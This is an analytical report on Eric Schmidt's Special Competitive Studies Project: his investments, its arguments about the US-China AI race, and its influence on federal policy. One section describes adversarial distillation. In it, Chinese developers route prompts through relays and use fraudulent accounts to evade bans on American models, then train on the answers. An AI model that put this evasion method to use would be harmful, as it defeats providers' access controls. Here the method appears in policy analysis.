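The best-known criticism of Schmidt is that he invested in AI companies while he chaired the Commission. In October 2022 CNBC's Eamon Javers reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 such investments during that time. One was in Beacon, a logistics startup that used AI, about five months after his appointment. Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest even though it was technically legal.

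The number 50 is a count of deals, so it indicates how active Schmidt was as an investor but not how much money was at stake. Some of the companies may have failed, and others may have had no use for anything the Commission recommended.

Schmidt's spokesperson told CNBC that he had complied with the rules, and CNBC reported no indication that he had broken any. The 38-page ethics disclosure in EPIC's records supports part of that defense, because it shows that he reported his finances to the government. But Shaub objected to the arrangement itself, and disclosing investments to an ethics office doesn't remove the incentive they create. It also doesn't tell readers of a public report what its chair owns.

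Two months after CNBC's story, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about Schmidt and asked how the Pentagon guarded against conflicts of interest among its outside advisers.

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for government employees, including many temporary ones, to work on official matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. But it covers fairly specific matters, such as a contract or a regulation aimed at one industry, and often doesn't cover advice on broad national policy. The Commission recommended tens of billions of dollars for AI research, which would probably have helped AI investors in general, but a direct effect on any one of Schmidt's companies would be hard to show. Part-time advisers also usually file their financial disclosures confidentially.

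There is a reasonable case for tolerating this. Congress wanted people who understood AI, and in 2018 many of those who understood it best worked for AI companies or invested in them. Schmidt was one of 15 members, and the others all agreed with him, including those with no company to favor. But he was the chair, and four other members also worked for large technology companies. The government could have kept the expertise and asked the chair to publish his holdings.

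The 2021 tax return also shows that the Schmidt Fund gave $3 million that year to the New Venture Fund, a charity that hosts projects for other donors, for a project called America's Frontier Fund. America's Frontier Fund is a nonprofit that invests in technologies important to national security, and Gilman Louie, another former member of the Commission, came to lead it. Because this was a grant, Schmidt wouldn't get the money back if the investments did well. But he was now paying for both policy advice on which technologies the country needed and a fund that would invest in them.

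The foundation also buys services from companies close to the Schmidts. In 2021 it paid Hillspire, the family's investment office, $2.4 million for legal, accounting, investment and other services. It also paid Futures Action Network, a company at the foundation's address, $11 million for advice on grants. Tax law generally forbids deals between a foundation and its insiders but allows reasonable payments for services the foundation needs. The Schmidt Fund reported that its dealings with insiders fell within the exceptions. These sums are for the foundation as a whole, so they don't show that anyone profited from SCSP.

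Schmidt's holdings today may matter more than the ones he had in 2021. His reported stake of about 1% in Anthropic was worth nearly $13 billion after the company's first day of trading. If he still has the whole stake, a change in government policy that raised Anthropic's value by 0.1% would gain him nearly $13 million, roughly what SCSP appears to have spent in 2022.

Anthropic would probably benefit if Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips or to distill American models, and it would lose if the government stopped companies from training more powerful models. SCSP's general aim of American leadership therefore fits Schmidt's financial interest well. But Schmidt may sincerely hold a belief that also profits him, and he was warning about competition with China before Anthropic was founded in 2021. He may have bought the stake because he expected AI to be important, which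 is also his stated reason for founding SCSP.

His other businesses include Swift Beat, a drone company that agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine, and Relativity Space. Both make products the Pentagon might want to buy.

Schmidt had to report his finances to government ethics officials when he served on the Commission, but chairing a private policy organization doesn't require him to. The Schmidt Fund's tax returns cover the foundation's investments but not his own.

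## The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China

Schmidt could profit if Washington takes SCSP's advice, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. SCSP made its case most fully in *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), which describes the problem, and *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), which proposes a strategy. Broadly, it argues that AI is a general source of economic and military power, and that free societies would suffer if an authoritarian state led in it. In its view, the American lead is in doubt, and the years from 2025 to 2030 will determine who comes out ahead. Markets won't secure the lead on their own, it says, so the government has to organize the country to win.

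Someone could accept part of this argument without accepting the rest. For example, they could fear Chinese leadership in AI and still see nothing special about 2030.

### AI as a source of power

SCSP classes AI with steam power and the internet, as a technology with uses in so many industries that it could make whole countries richer and stronger. It expects AI to speed up research in other fields, such as drug discovery, batteries and fusion energy. It also expects AI to bring military advantages, and in 2022 it warned that China could combine autonomous systems, robotics and cheap mass production to build weapons that outmatch America's.

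A country with slightly worse AI models but many more robots could get more out of AI than the country with the best models. Steam engines made countries rich by running in factories and on railways, and the country with the best designs didn't automatically have the most engines. SCSP accepts a version of this point. In 2024 it called American leadership in AI "necessary but insufficient" and named five other technologies that would shape the contest: biotechnology, advanced networks, computing hardware, energy and manufacturing. A lead in models is therefore only part of what SCSP wants.

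### What losing would look like

In its 2022 report, SCSP imagined a future in which China wins. Chinese companies capture trillions of dollars from new technologies. Countries that depend on Chinese networks, including American allies, become unwilling to oppose Beijing. Other governments copy its methods of surveillance, and Chinese platforms shape what people read. China annexes Taiwan. It also cuts off America's supply of rare earth minerals and advanced chips, which cripples the military and causes a depression.

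The losing scenario that SCSP calls "plausible" assumes that China dominates nearly everything, including digital infrastructure, technology platforms and critical manufacturing. It doesn't show what would happen if Chinese AI models became a few months better than American ones. Some of the harms also have little to do with AI; China could restrict rare earths without good AI models, for example. SCSP adds that the world would be darker even if only some of this happened. That is reasonable, but it would then have to argue for each harm separately.

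SCSP's argument about dependence is stronger. Whoever supplies a country's phone network may be able to spy on it or disrupt it, which is why the US government campaigned against Chinese 5G equipment. Dependence on AI varies more, depending on how a company gets the model. A company that uses a Chinese model over the internet can lose access overnight, while one that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. The downloaded model may still carry Chinese censorship or hidden flaws, and the company would still rely on China for updates. SCSP published its scenario two months before ChatGPT came out, and the scenario's examples are mostly networks, apps and supply chains.

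### How far ahead American models are

In 2022 SCSP judged that the United States had a "small lead" in AI and that China was catching up quickly. It thought China was already ahead in 5G, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 SCSP report, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare American and Chinese models. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, then rose to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP estimated the earlier values by eye from a chart, so a difference of a point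 or two means little.

Other estimates are in months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to an article on distillation in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the American and British governments had jointly tested its cyber capabilities and concluded that it was probably closer to six months behind. His own estimate for AI in general was six to eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, and the governments' estimate was at the short end of Amodei's range.

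The governments' estimate deserves the most weight because neither government sells models, but it was preliminary and covered only one kind of ability. Together, the estimates suggest that the United States has kept a short lead over China since early 2025.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on what the model is used for. If a model can find security holes in other countries' software, having it six months early could be very valuable, but a factory loses much less by installing a model six months late.

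### SCSP's technology scorecard

SCSP also publishes its own comparisons of the two countries. Its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) updated one covering 12 technologies, and in 2026 SCSP moved to a more formal Tech Scorecard. The scorecard rates each country on innovation, industrial capacity, market, talent and "national leverage," which is roughly how well the government supports the industry.

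According to SCSP's methodology paper, its analysts choose metrics to suit each technology, such as the number of robots a country makes. They rate each metric's importance as high, medium or low and score both countries on it from 1 to 5. They then average the scores within each category, giving more weight to the more important metrics. They don't combine the five category scores into a total, so calling an overall winner is a matter of judgment.

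The importance ratings can affect which country leads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a category has two metrics. The United States scores 5 on research and 2 on output, while China scores 3 and 5. The United States leads 4.25 to 3.5 if research counts three times as much as output, but China leads 4.5 to 2.75 if output counts three times as much as research.

SCSP acknowledges that expert judgment makes the scorecard subjective and that Chinese data may be missing or wrong. It tries to limit bias by consulting several experts and giving them a clear rubric. The table shows its findings so far, taken from *State of Competition* (2026).

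| Technology | SCSP's assessment |
|---|---|
| Robotics for manufacturing | China leads in four of the five categories |
| Autonomous vehicles | The United States has better technology, but China has more industrial capacity and a unified plan for deployment |
| Quantum | The United States has a slight overall lead |
| Biotechnology | The United States leads in innovation, commercialization and talent, but the gap is narrowing |
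| Small modular reactors | The United States leads in innovation, China in building and deploying |

The United States does worst in robotics. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to SCSP's *The Robot Deficit*, and its universities have started about 100 robotics majors. The United States keeps a narrow lead in innovation, mostly because of the software that controls robots.

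SCSP describes the American position in all five technologies as weak, eroding or at risk. That may be correct, but SCSP built the scorecard partly to show what a White House technology council could produce, and its leaders have wanted such a council since they ran the Commission.

None of the five scorecards covers AI models, which are central to SCSP's argument. Epoch's index is probably better evidence about models than a scorecard would be, because an outside group compiles it from test results.

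### What the distillation report counts

In its October 2026 report, SCSP argues that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through distillation. The report says a developer typically sends prompts to an American model through a "transfer station," a relay that hides their origin and gets around bans on Chinese users, then trains its own model on the answers. Developers mainly try to copy skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools.

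The main numbers come from Anthropic, which accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 28.8 million of them to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release.

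SCSP points out that the four companies' figures add up to 45.35 million, more than the headline total. Rounding probably explains the difference. Anthropic made its accusations in two batches, and the first covered over 16 million interactions by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Senate testimony by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026). Adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to 16 million gives exactly 44.8 million.

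SCSP describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and SCSP's chair reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy in a joint warning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

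It is much harder to say how far distillation has closed the gap. DeepSeek had by far the fewest recorded exchanges with Claude, yet its R1 model brought China closest to the American frontier. The figures cover only Claude, however, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies. Alibaba's exchanges, nearly two-thirds of the total, took place between April and June 2026, after the last point on SCSP's chart of the gap. SCSP itself cautions that the narrowing gap doesn't prove distillation was the cause, and it credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

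The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, goes further in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. It argues that such a steady lag fits a cycle of copying better than independent innovation, and that the American lead might otherwise be "far larger than seven months." But a steady lag could also appear if Chinese developers learned from published research or got each generation of chips late. McGuire thinks distillation replaces only part of the training process and that companies need a lot of computing power for the rest.

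### How long a lead in models can last

If distillation works even moderately well, each American advance also helps the companies that are behind. American developers can stay ahead by continuing to improve, but they will find it hard to widen their lead.

Open weights make models even harder to contain. In 2024 SCSP expected open models to keep lagging behind the best closed ones, mainly because making them larger is expensive and technically difficult. Open models do still lag, but the gap is now small, and the best open model is Chinese. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8%. The figures come from a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use,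 since someone can download a model and never run it.

A Just Security article on American strategy argues that Chinese open-weight models have exposed the limits of trying to deny China technology, and that the approach suits "a world that no longer exists." This is more convincing for models than for chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so large that it needs advanced chips in data centers, and American companies make almost all of those chips. The White House has also accused Moonshot of training the model on banned American chips in Thailand. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's shortage of computing power as "large and growing" because of export controls.

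A lead in chips looks more durable than a lead in models, despite the smuggling Sullivan described. This part of the evidence supports SCSP's case for enforcing export controls more than it supports rushing to build the next model.

### Several contests at once

SCSP's most recent work focuses more on who uses AI. Its home page lists an October 2026 report titled *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, and a country can be good at it without having the best models.

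Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, argued in 2026 that Beijing had already chosen something like this. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. He thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if all that mattered were computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. But Chinese officials and most of the industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products.

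Chan made the same case to a House committee in April. He attributes China's choice partly to constraints on its industry, so it may not reflect a lack of ambition. A country short of chips has good reason to make efficient models, and might pursue AGI harder if it had more chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about building AGI.

There is good evidence that the Chinese approach attracts users. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights bring in users, whose use leads to better models and still more users. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Kimi K3 is an exception to the low prices, since Moonshot charges more for it than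 American companies charge for some versions of their flagship models.

SCSP's robotics scorecard fits Chan's account well. It shows China using robots on a huge scale while the United States leads in the most advanced software. That should worry anyone who wants the United States to lead in every technology, but building a better chatbot would do little to change it.

### Why 2030

SCSP argued in 2022 that the years from 2025 to 2030 would be critical. It said China's economic and demographic prospects were worsening, so its leaders might take more risks before their chance passed. Companies and countries would be choosing their platforms for AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Europe and China were writing rules for digital technology while the United States debated. A presidential term would also begin in 2025, and officials would need new recommendations then.

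The last reason is a good one for publishing a report, but it has no bearing on when the contest ends. The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. SCSP supports the claim that China's window is closing with a forecast it commissioned from a consulting firm. On Taiwan, it cites a news story. According to the headline, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, believed China wanted to be able to take the island by 2027 but saw "No Near-term Intent to Invade."

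A 2017 Chinese government plan aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This is fairly good evidence of what China's leaders want, but it isn't evidence that whichever country leads in 2030 will stay ahead.

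SCSP's deadline matters so much only if that second claim is true. If China's prospects worsen as SCSP expects, a Chinese lead in 2030 might be easier to reverse than one today. An early lead could last in chip factories, which take years to build, or in phone networks, which are expensive to replace. It seems less likely to last in models that competitors can match within months. An AI system that improved itself faster than anyone could copy it would change this, but in 2022 SCSP didn't give that as a reason for its deadline.

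*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, criticizes a belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud computing and frontier research. Rhodium thinks this belief overestimates how readily other governments will give up sovereignty for access to American technology. There are similar reasons to doubt that China could gain a permanent lead.

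SCSP modeled its 2024 report on NSC-68, a secret government paper from 1950 that called for a military buildup against the Soviet Union. NSC-68 also had a deadline, treating 1954 as the year when the Soviet Union might have enough atomic bombs for a devastating surprise attack. No attack came, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the buildup worked. After 2030, SCSP's deadline may be just as hard to judge.

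### Markets and government

SCSP argues that market incentives produced the reliance on foreign chip factories that the Commission had warned about. It says that 98% of the chips the Pentagon needs come from plants "in the PRC's shadow," counting assembly and packaging. American companies saved money by using cheap foreign suppliers, and investors preferred businesses with high profit margins and quick returns. These choices made sense for each company. No company would bear all the losses if a war or blockade cut off the supply, so none had enough reason to prevent the reliance.

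That is a strong case for government help with chips. The case is weaker for AI models, which private investors are funding on an enormous scale. It may be stronger for robots, because SCSP finds that American investors favor software over hardware.

SCSP also wants the government to lead because it sees China as better organized. But David Lin, who represented SCSP in testimony to the congressional commission on China (Lin, 2025), argues in the later *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) that market forces drive China's rise in AI as much as the state does. China has 5,100 AI companies, and more than 30 provincial governments back competing favorites, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and its competitors followed within days. If Lin is right, the United States shouldn't assume that China's success comes from central planning.

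SCSP's 2022 plan calls for a hub that would coordinate agencies and companies, analyze technologies and carry out action plans with concrete goals, using public and private money. SCSP doesn't propose central planning for America. It wants AI governance to focus on high-consequence uses and rely mainly on existing regulators.

In 2024 SCSP offered three courses of action: continue as before, withdraw from the world, or mobilize "the Technological, Economic, and Military Strength of the Free World." It chose mobilization. NSC-68 had presented almost the same choices, plus a fourth, war. As SCSP notes, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the aim of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision. Listing two unattractive alternatives is a good way to force a decision, but it can leave out better options. For example, the United States could compete hard in chips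 and weapons while negotiating limits on particular dangers. SCSP allows some engagement with China, but as part of mobilization.

*Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, suggests a more cooperative approach. Both countries would keep their national security programs but treat civilian AI as a global public good, and American and Chinese developers would work together on safety. Separating the two is difficult because the same model can serve both civilian and national security purposes. Businesses can use Kimi K3 for office work, for example, and two governments tested its ability to help with cyberattacks.

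### Whether it is a race

Some scholars object to the word "race". In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, warned that the language could do harm even if no race existed, by making cooperation look naive and encouraging countries to start competing because they believed others already were. They considered an actual race a second danger and victory a third, since the winner might hold too much power.

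Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. By then many Americans were describing a race with China to build AGI or superintelligence. He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to build either, but that the idea of a race was influencing American policy anyway.

The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it, and that gentler language from American officials wouldn't end it. Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, describes AI as a contest "between nations over global power and influence," though he thinks China and the United States are running different races. China has published its ambitions for 2030. Washington restricts chip sales, and Chinese companies look for ways around the restrictions.

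The reply is right about rivalry, but a race also needs a finish line, and SCSP hasn't identified one. It describes success as a world in which democracies are prosperous, their supply chains are secure and their enemies are afraid to attack. A country could reach that position in 2030 and lose it in 2035. This affects how much risk is worth taking, because a delay of a few months could be decisive in a race that ends in 2030 but is one disadvantage among others in a rivalry with no end date.

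## How SCSP's work reaches government

SCSP can't make policy itself, so its argument about China matters only if it persuades people who can. It reaches them through private commissions, written advice, events and training. SCSP is clearly good at getting officials to attend, but it is much harder to tell whether attending changes their plans.

### Private commissions with senators as chairs

SCSP's six panels cover broad subjects such as defense and the economy. Since 2024 it has also set up commissions on single technologies. Its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, co-chairs each one with sitting senators. The fusion commission started in the fall of 2024 under Republican James Risch and Democrat Maria Cantwell. On March 5, 2026, SCSP launched a 14-member quantum commission, whose co-chairs include Republican Todd Young. A robotics commission followed 12 days later under Republican Ted Budd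 and Democrat Elissa Slotkin.

SCSP created the robotics group, the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which is not a government body despite its name. SCSP (2026) named 14 commissioners besides the co-chairs. Ten of them work for or advise companies or investment firms, including Nvidia, AMD, General Motors and Boston Dynamics. The commission released a preliminary report with 10 findings in October 2026, and its final report is due in March 2027.

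The fusion commission finished its work with a final report in October 2025. Its members had heard 48 briefings since their preliminary report that February, according to SCSP (2025). The briefers included 12 current and former representatives of the Department of Energy, and the directors of two of the department's laboratories were commissioners, so the commission's advice to the department was based partly on what the department's own people had told it. The heads of Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, two companies trying to build fusion plants, were also commissioners. Their companies could benefit from the $10 billion the commission asked the government to spend.

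### Memos, testimony and training

SCSP published a series of "Memos to the President" in early 2025, as the Trump administration took office. Abigail Kukura, one of SCSP's directors, told The Robot Report that its five-page *National Robotics Strategy* (2025) grew partly out of a robotics summit SCSP had held the previous October. Many of the strategy's recommendations name an agency and a power it already has. For example, SCSP wanted the Commerce Department to restrict Chinese robot parts under its existing authority over technology supply chains. Officials can act on such recommendations without waiting for Congress, and this kind of advice generally falls outside the lobbying ban on private foundations.

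SCSP's senior advisers wrote its *Defense Paper Series 2025* (2025) for the team drafting that year's National Defense Strategy. SCSP also prepared slides that appear on the website of an organization of state nuclear regulators. These regulators matter to SCSP because states will help license fusion machines. SCSP's vice president for policy and its director for defense took reporters' questions on the record at a Defense Writers Group (2025) session. Bajraktari now co-hosts a live technology briefing twice a week.

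SCSP's leaders and staff have given formal evidence to Congress or its advisory bodies at least three times. Schmidt testified to a House committee in April 2025, and David Lin testified to the congressional commission on China the same year. In October 2023 Bajraktari spoke at the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings run by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three other senators. In his *Written Statement*, he asked for $32 billion for non-defense AI research, a higher cap on visas for skilled workers, and a White House technology council. Most of these proposals came from the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, published two and a half years earlier.

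Training is a slower route. SCSP runs the International Strategy Forum, the fellowship it took over from the Schmidt Fund, and in 2023 it held workshops on national security and technology at several universities. A fellow might take ten years to reach a job with any power over policy, and by then it would be hard to say what the fellowship had contributed.

### The AI+ Expo

SCSP's largest event is the AI+ Expo, a trade show and conference in Washington. The first, in May 2024, had more than 150 exhibitors and 200 sessions, according to The Washington Times (2024). *Exhibit in 2027*, SCSP's sales page for the next expo, advertises more than 18,000 registered attendees, 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors, though some people who register for an event don't attend. Booths cost from $2,200 for a startup to $50,500 for 900 square feet. SCSP describes the attendees as "key decision makers," but its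 own list of who comes includes students.

Even so, the mix of people is unusual. WTOP's *Robots roam the floor among racing drones at this AI expo* (2025) reported that state governments came to the 2025 expo hoping to persuade technology companies to relocate. The exhibitors advertised for 2026 included Microsoft, Google, Meta, the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, according to a George Washington University listing. SCSP's *Schedule at a Glance* listed speakers including the acting secretary of labor, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, a Lockheed Martin executive and Keith Strier of AMD, whom SCSP had named to its robotics commission two months earlier. A separate national security forum, The Exchange, ran alongside the expo.

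Officials also use SCSP's events to announce policies. At its September 2022 summit, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage over its rivals in certain technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible. In testimony to the congressional commission on China, Martijn Rasser, now a vice president at SCSP, called this the most important part of the speech (Rasser, 2023). The speech is good evidence that SCSP can attract senior officials, but it doesn't show that SCSP influenced the policy.

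### The Taiwan war games

In 2023 SCSP and the RAND Corporation ran three war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such games in Washington usually rely on strategists and military officers, but the main players in these were technologists from Silicon Valley companies, defense startups and traditional contractors. *These technologies could defeat China's missile barrage and defend Taiwan* (Mitre and Bajraktari, 2023) describes the results. Jim Mitre worked at RAND, and Ylber Bajraktari is an SCSP adviser, not its chief executive.

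The first game identified military problems that were hard to solve. In the second, the technologists came up with 82 possible solutions and narrowed them to 17, based on how well each might work and how feasible it was. The 17 included cheap drones that imitate more valuable targets, mobile sea mines, and translation software for American and Taiwanese troops. The third game explored how those 17 solutions would affect American operations. A panel of current and former officials from the United States, Taiwan and Australia reviewed the ideas.

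RAND then estimated how much the 17 solutions would help. In the first game, the United States had lost more than 100 of its most modern fighter aircraft, mostly to missiles that hit them on the ground. With the solutions in place, it lost about 50% fewer in the first five days, while China lost about 70% more fighters. The share of its amphibious force that China lost rose from about half to at least two-thirds.

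Mitre and Bajraktari concluded that the Pentagon could gain a lot from existing technology, especially software that helps allied forces share information. They also thought technology companies would help the government in a crisis, though they acknowledged that the participants in the Pentagon-style war game might not be representative. People who agree to join one are probably more willing to help than most.

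The percentages don't show which solutions the Pentagon should buy, because RAND estimated the effect of many solutions together. Mitre and Bajraktari warned that the results depended on many assumptions and "could have a wide variation." They also noted that China could get many of the same technologies. Not everything on the list was ready to use. Smart mines existed, for example, but nobody had yet developed the swarming behavior the players wanted. The exercise was a good way to collect ideas from people the Pentagon doesn't usually hear from, but a weak basis for predicting how a war would go.

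### What would count as influence

The government often does things that resemble SCSP's earlier recommendations, but SCSP didn't necessarily cause them. Some officials agreed with SCSP to begin with, many people in Washington share its views on China, and several groups may propose the same thing in the same year. People also move between SCSP and the government. Paul Dabbar, for instance, served on the fusion commission and became deputy secretary of commerce.

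An official document that cites SCSP, or repeats a number or phrase that only SCSP had used, would be stronger evidence. So would an official changing position after hearing from SCSP. Emails and early drafts would be better still. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover SCSP or Congress, but it does cover federal agencies, so anyone could request an agency's correspondence with SCSP.

The $32 billion goal for AI research partly meets this standard. In May 2024, the four senators who had run the Insight Forum published a roadmap for AI policy. They set a goal of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI and credited the number to the Commission. The influence on what senators said they wanted was therefore mainly the Commission's, and SCSP's contribution was to keep repeating the number. Federal spending on this research stayed far below the goal.

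### An office to compare technologies

SCSP has also pushed for an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would tell the White House how American technology compares with that of other countries. In his 2023 statement, Bajraktari said it would provide "independent horizon-scanning analysis on global long-term technology trends" and identify the technologies that matter for national security.

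By then, senators had already introduced a bill for an office with the same name as the one SCSP proposed and a very similar job. Mark Warner, Michael Bennet and Ben Sasse proposed the office on June 9, 2022, to measure America's position in important new technologies against its competitors', according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2022).

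The dates make it less likely that the idea came from SCSP. The senators introduced the bill three months before SCSP published *Mid-Decade Challenges*, and their announcement doesn't mention SCSP. *The American Technology Leadership Act*, a one-page summary by Bennet, Sasse and Warner, traces the proposal to two provisions that Bennet and Sasse wrote in 2021. One was for a national technology strategy, which the think tank CNAS (2021) also called for that July, before SCSP existed. The other was for a Technology Competitiveness Council, the name the Commission had used in its final report. SCSP's staff may have helped with the bill in private, but the public record suggests that the idea came from the Commission.

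SCSP's support became public when the senators tried again in June 2023, with Young in place of Sasse. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2023), the announcement from Senator Todd Young's office, includes endorsements from Bajraktari and from Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It identifies Bajraktari as head of both SCSP and the "SCSP Action Program," which may be a separate organization that the lobbying ban doesn't cover.

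The draft authorized $20 million for the office, according to The Washington Times (2023). But the 2022 bill did not advance after its introduction, as AIP's *American Technology Leadership Act of 2022* (2022) shows, and SCSP was still proposing the office in January 2025. Some senators agreed with SCSP, including one who now co-chairs its quantum commission, but their support was not enough to get the office created.

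### Fusion

The fusion commission came closer to getting what it wanted. In its final report, published on October 9, 2025, it asked the president to declare fusion a national security priority by executive order. It asked the energy secretary to appoint a single "Fusion Lead" with control over the budget and to consider a temporary project office as a step toward a permanent one. It also called for a one-time $10 billion investment and set a goal of starting construction on more than one demonstration plant by the end of 2028.

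Six weeks later, on November 20, the Energy Department created an Office of Fusion, which raised fusion's place in the department's hierarchy, according to *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie, 2025). In December, members of both parties introduced bills to write the office into law.

This apparent success for SCSP could have several other explanations. The department had an Office of Fusion Energy until 1996, according to Commercial Fusion's *Recalling a Prediction of the 1996 U.S. Fusion Restructuring Plan*, so the idea was not new. The White House had listed fusion among its research priorities in late September. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said on SCSP's podcast earlier that year that fusion had reached a "tipping point." The department also released a draft fusion roadmap in October that echoed its plans from 2023 and 2024, according to Nuclear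 News' *DOE’s latest fusion strategy aims for commercial energy by the 2030s* (2026).

The reorganization also eliminated, merged or renamed many other offices, and it probably took more than six weeks to plan. SCSP could have influenced it earlier, through the preliminary report or the many conversations its commissioners had with the department. But SCSP could just as easily have picked up the department's ideas in those conversations.

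The $10 billion request is easier to trace. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, cited SCSP's commission by name when she asked Darío Gil, a senior Energy Department official, whether he supported the investment. Gil didn't endorse the figure. He pointed instead to the department's own roadmap and to the $9 billion that venture capitalists had put into fusion, AIP reported. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, also had a paper asking for $10 billion, according to a news list on US Fusion Energy.

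### The AI Action Plan

The evidence that SCSP influenced the White House's AI Action Plan is weaker. SCSP's *Foreign Policy* (2025), one of its memos to the president, urged the government to "expand American-led and -supported technology platforms" to compete with Chinese ones. The plan, published six months later, called for working with industry on "full-stack AI export packages," according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). These packages would bundle products such as chips, models and software for buyers abroad. The two ideas are similar, but American technology companies had reason to seek the government's help with sales whether or not SCSP recommended it.

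SCSP (2025) made the fairly modest claim that the plan's main pillars "align broadly" with its vision. Other groups could say the same. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, had sent the administration comments on the plan and praised the result in *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025). The plan contained more than 90 actions, so almost any organization that wanted faster AI development could find something in it that matched its own views.

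### Robotics as a future test

In its February 2025 memo, SCSP criticized the United States for having no national robotics strategy while China had a series of them, and asked the White House to lead the writing of one. A year later, members of Congress introduced a bill to create an official robotics commission. The Robot Report noted that SCSP launched its own commission the following month, before the bill had passed.

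The official version would have powers that SCSP's lacks, including the authority to get information from any federal agency. The think tank ITIF supported it in *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026), citing Schmidt's commission on AI as proof that the approach works. An association of drone and robot makers made its own case to Congress that spring, in testimony by its representative, Robbins (2026). If the government adopts a robotics strategy, several groups will be able to claim some credit.

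The final robotics report could make SCSP's contribution to federal policy easier to measure. The commission has promised "clear, measurable benchmarks" for the use of robots, and a specific target is easier to trace than a general call for a strategy. If a federal plan later included one of those targets, and nobody else had proposed it first, that would be good evidence that SCSP influenced the plan. A bill from Budd or Slotkin would be harder to interpret, because they would be acting on recommendations they had helped write.

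## What SCSP says about AI safety, regulation and slowing down

SCSP usually asks the government to spend money, coordinate or move faster. In 2023, as ChatGPT spread and Congress held repeated hearings on AI, it also wrote several papers on AI regulation.

### Where to put a regulator

SCSP's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023) is about which part of the government should regulate AI. SCSP wanted existing agencies to do most of the regulating in their own fields, so that a financial regulator, for example, would handle AI in lending. A new authority could help them decide which uses of AI were important enough to regulate. Companies would submit AI tools for case-by-case review by either the new authority or the relevant agency.

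The authority could be a new agency, an office inside an existing one such as the Commerce Department, or a unit in the White House. A new agency would gather expertise in one place, but it would cost the most to set up and could draw work away from the specialists. An office in an existing agency would be cheaper and faster to set up, though other agencies might not see it as neutral. A White House unit would coordinate well but couldn't issue regulations itself.

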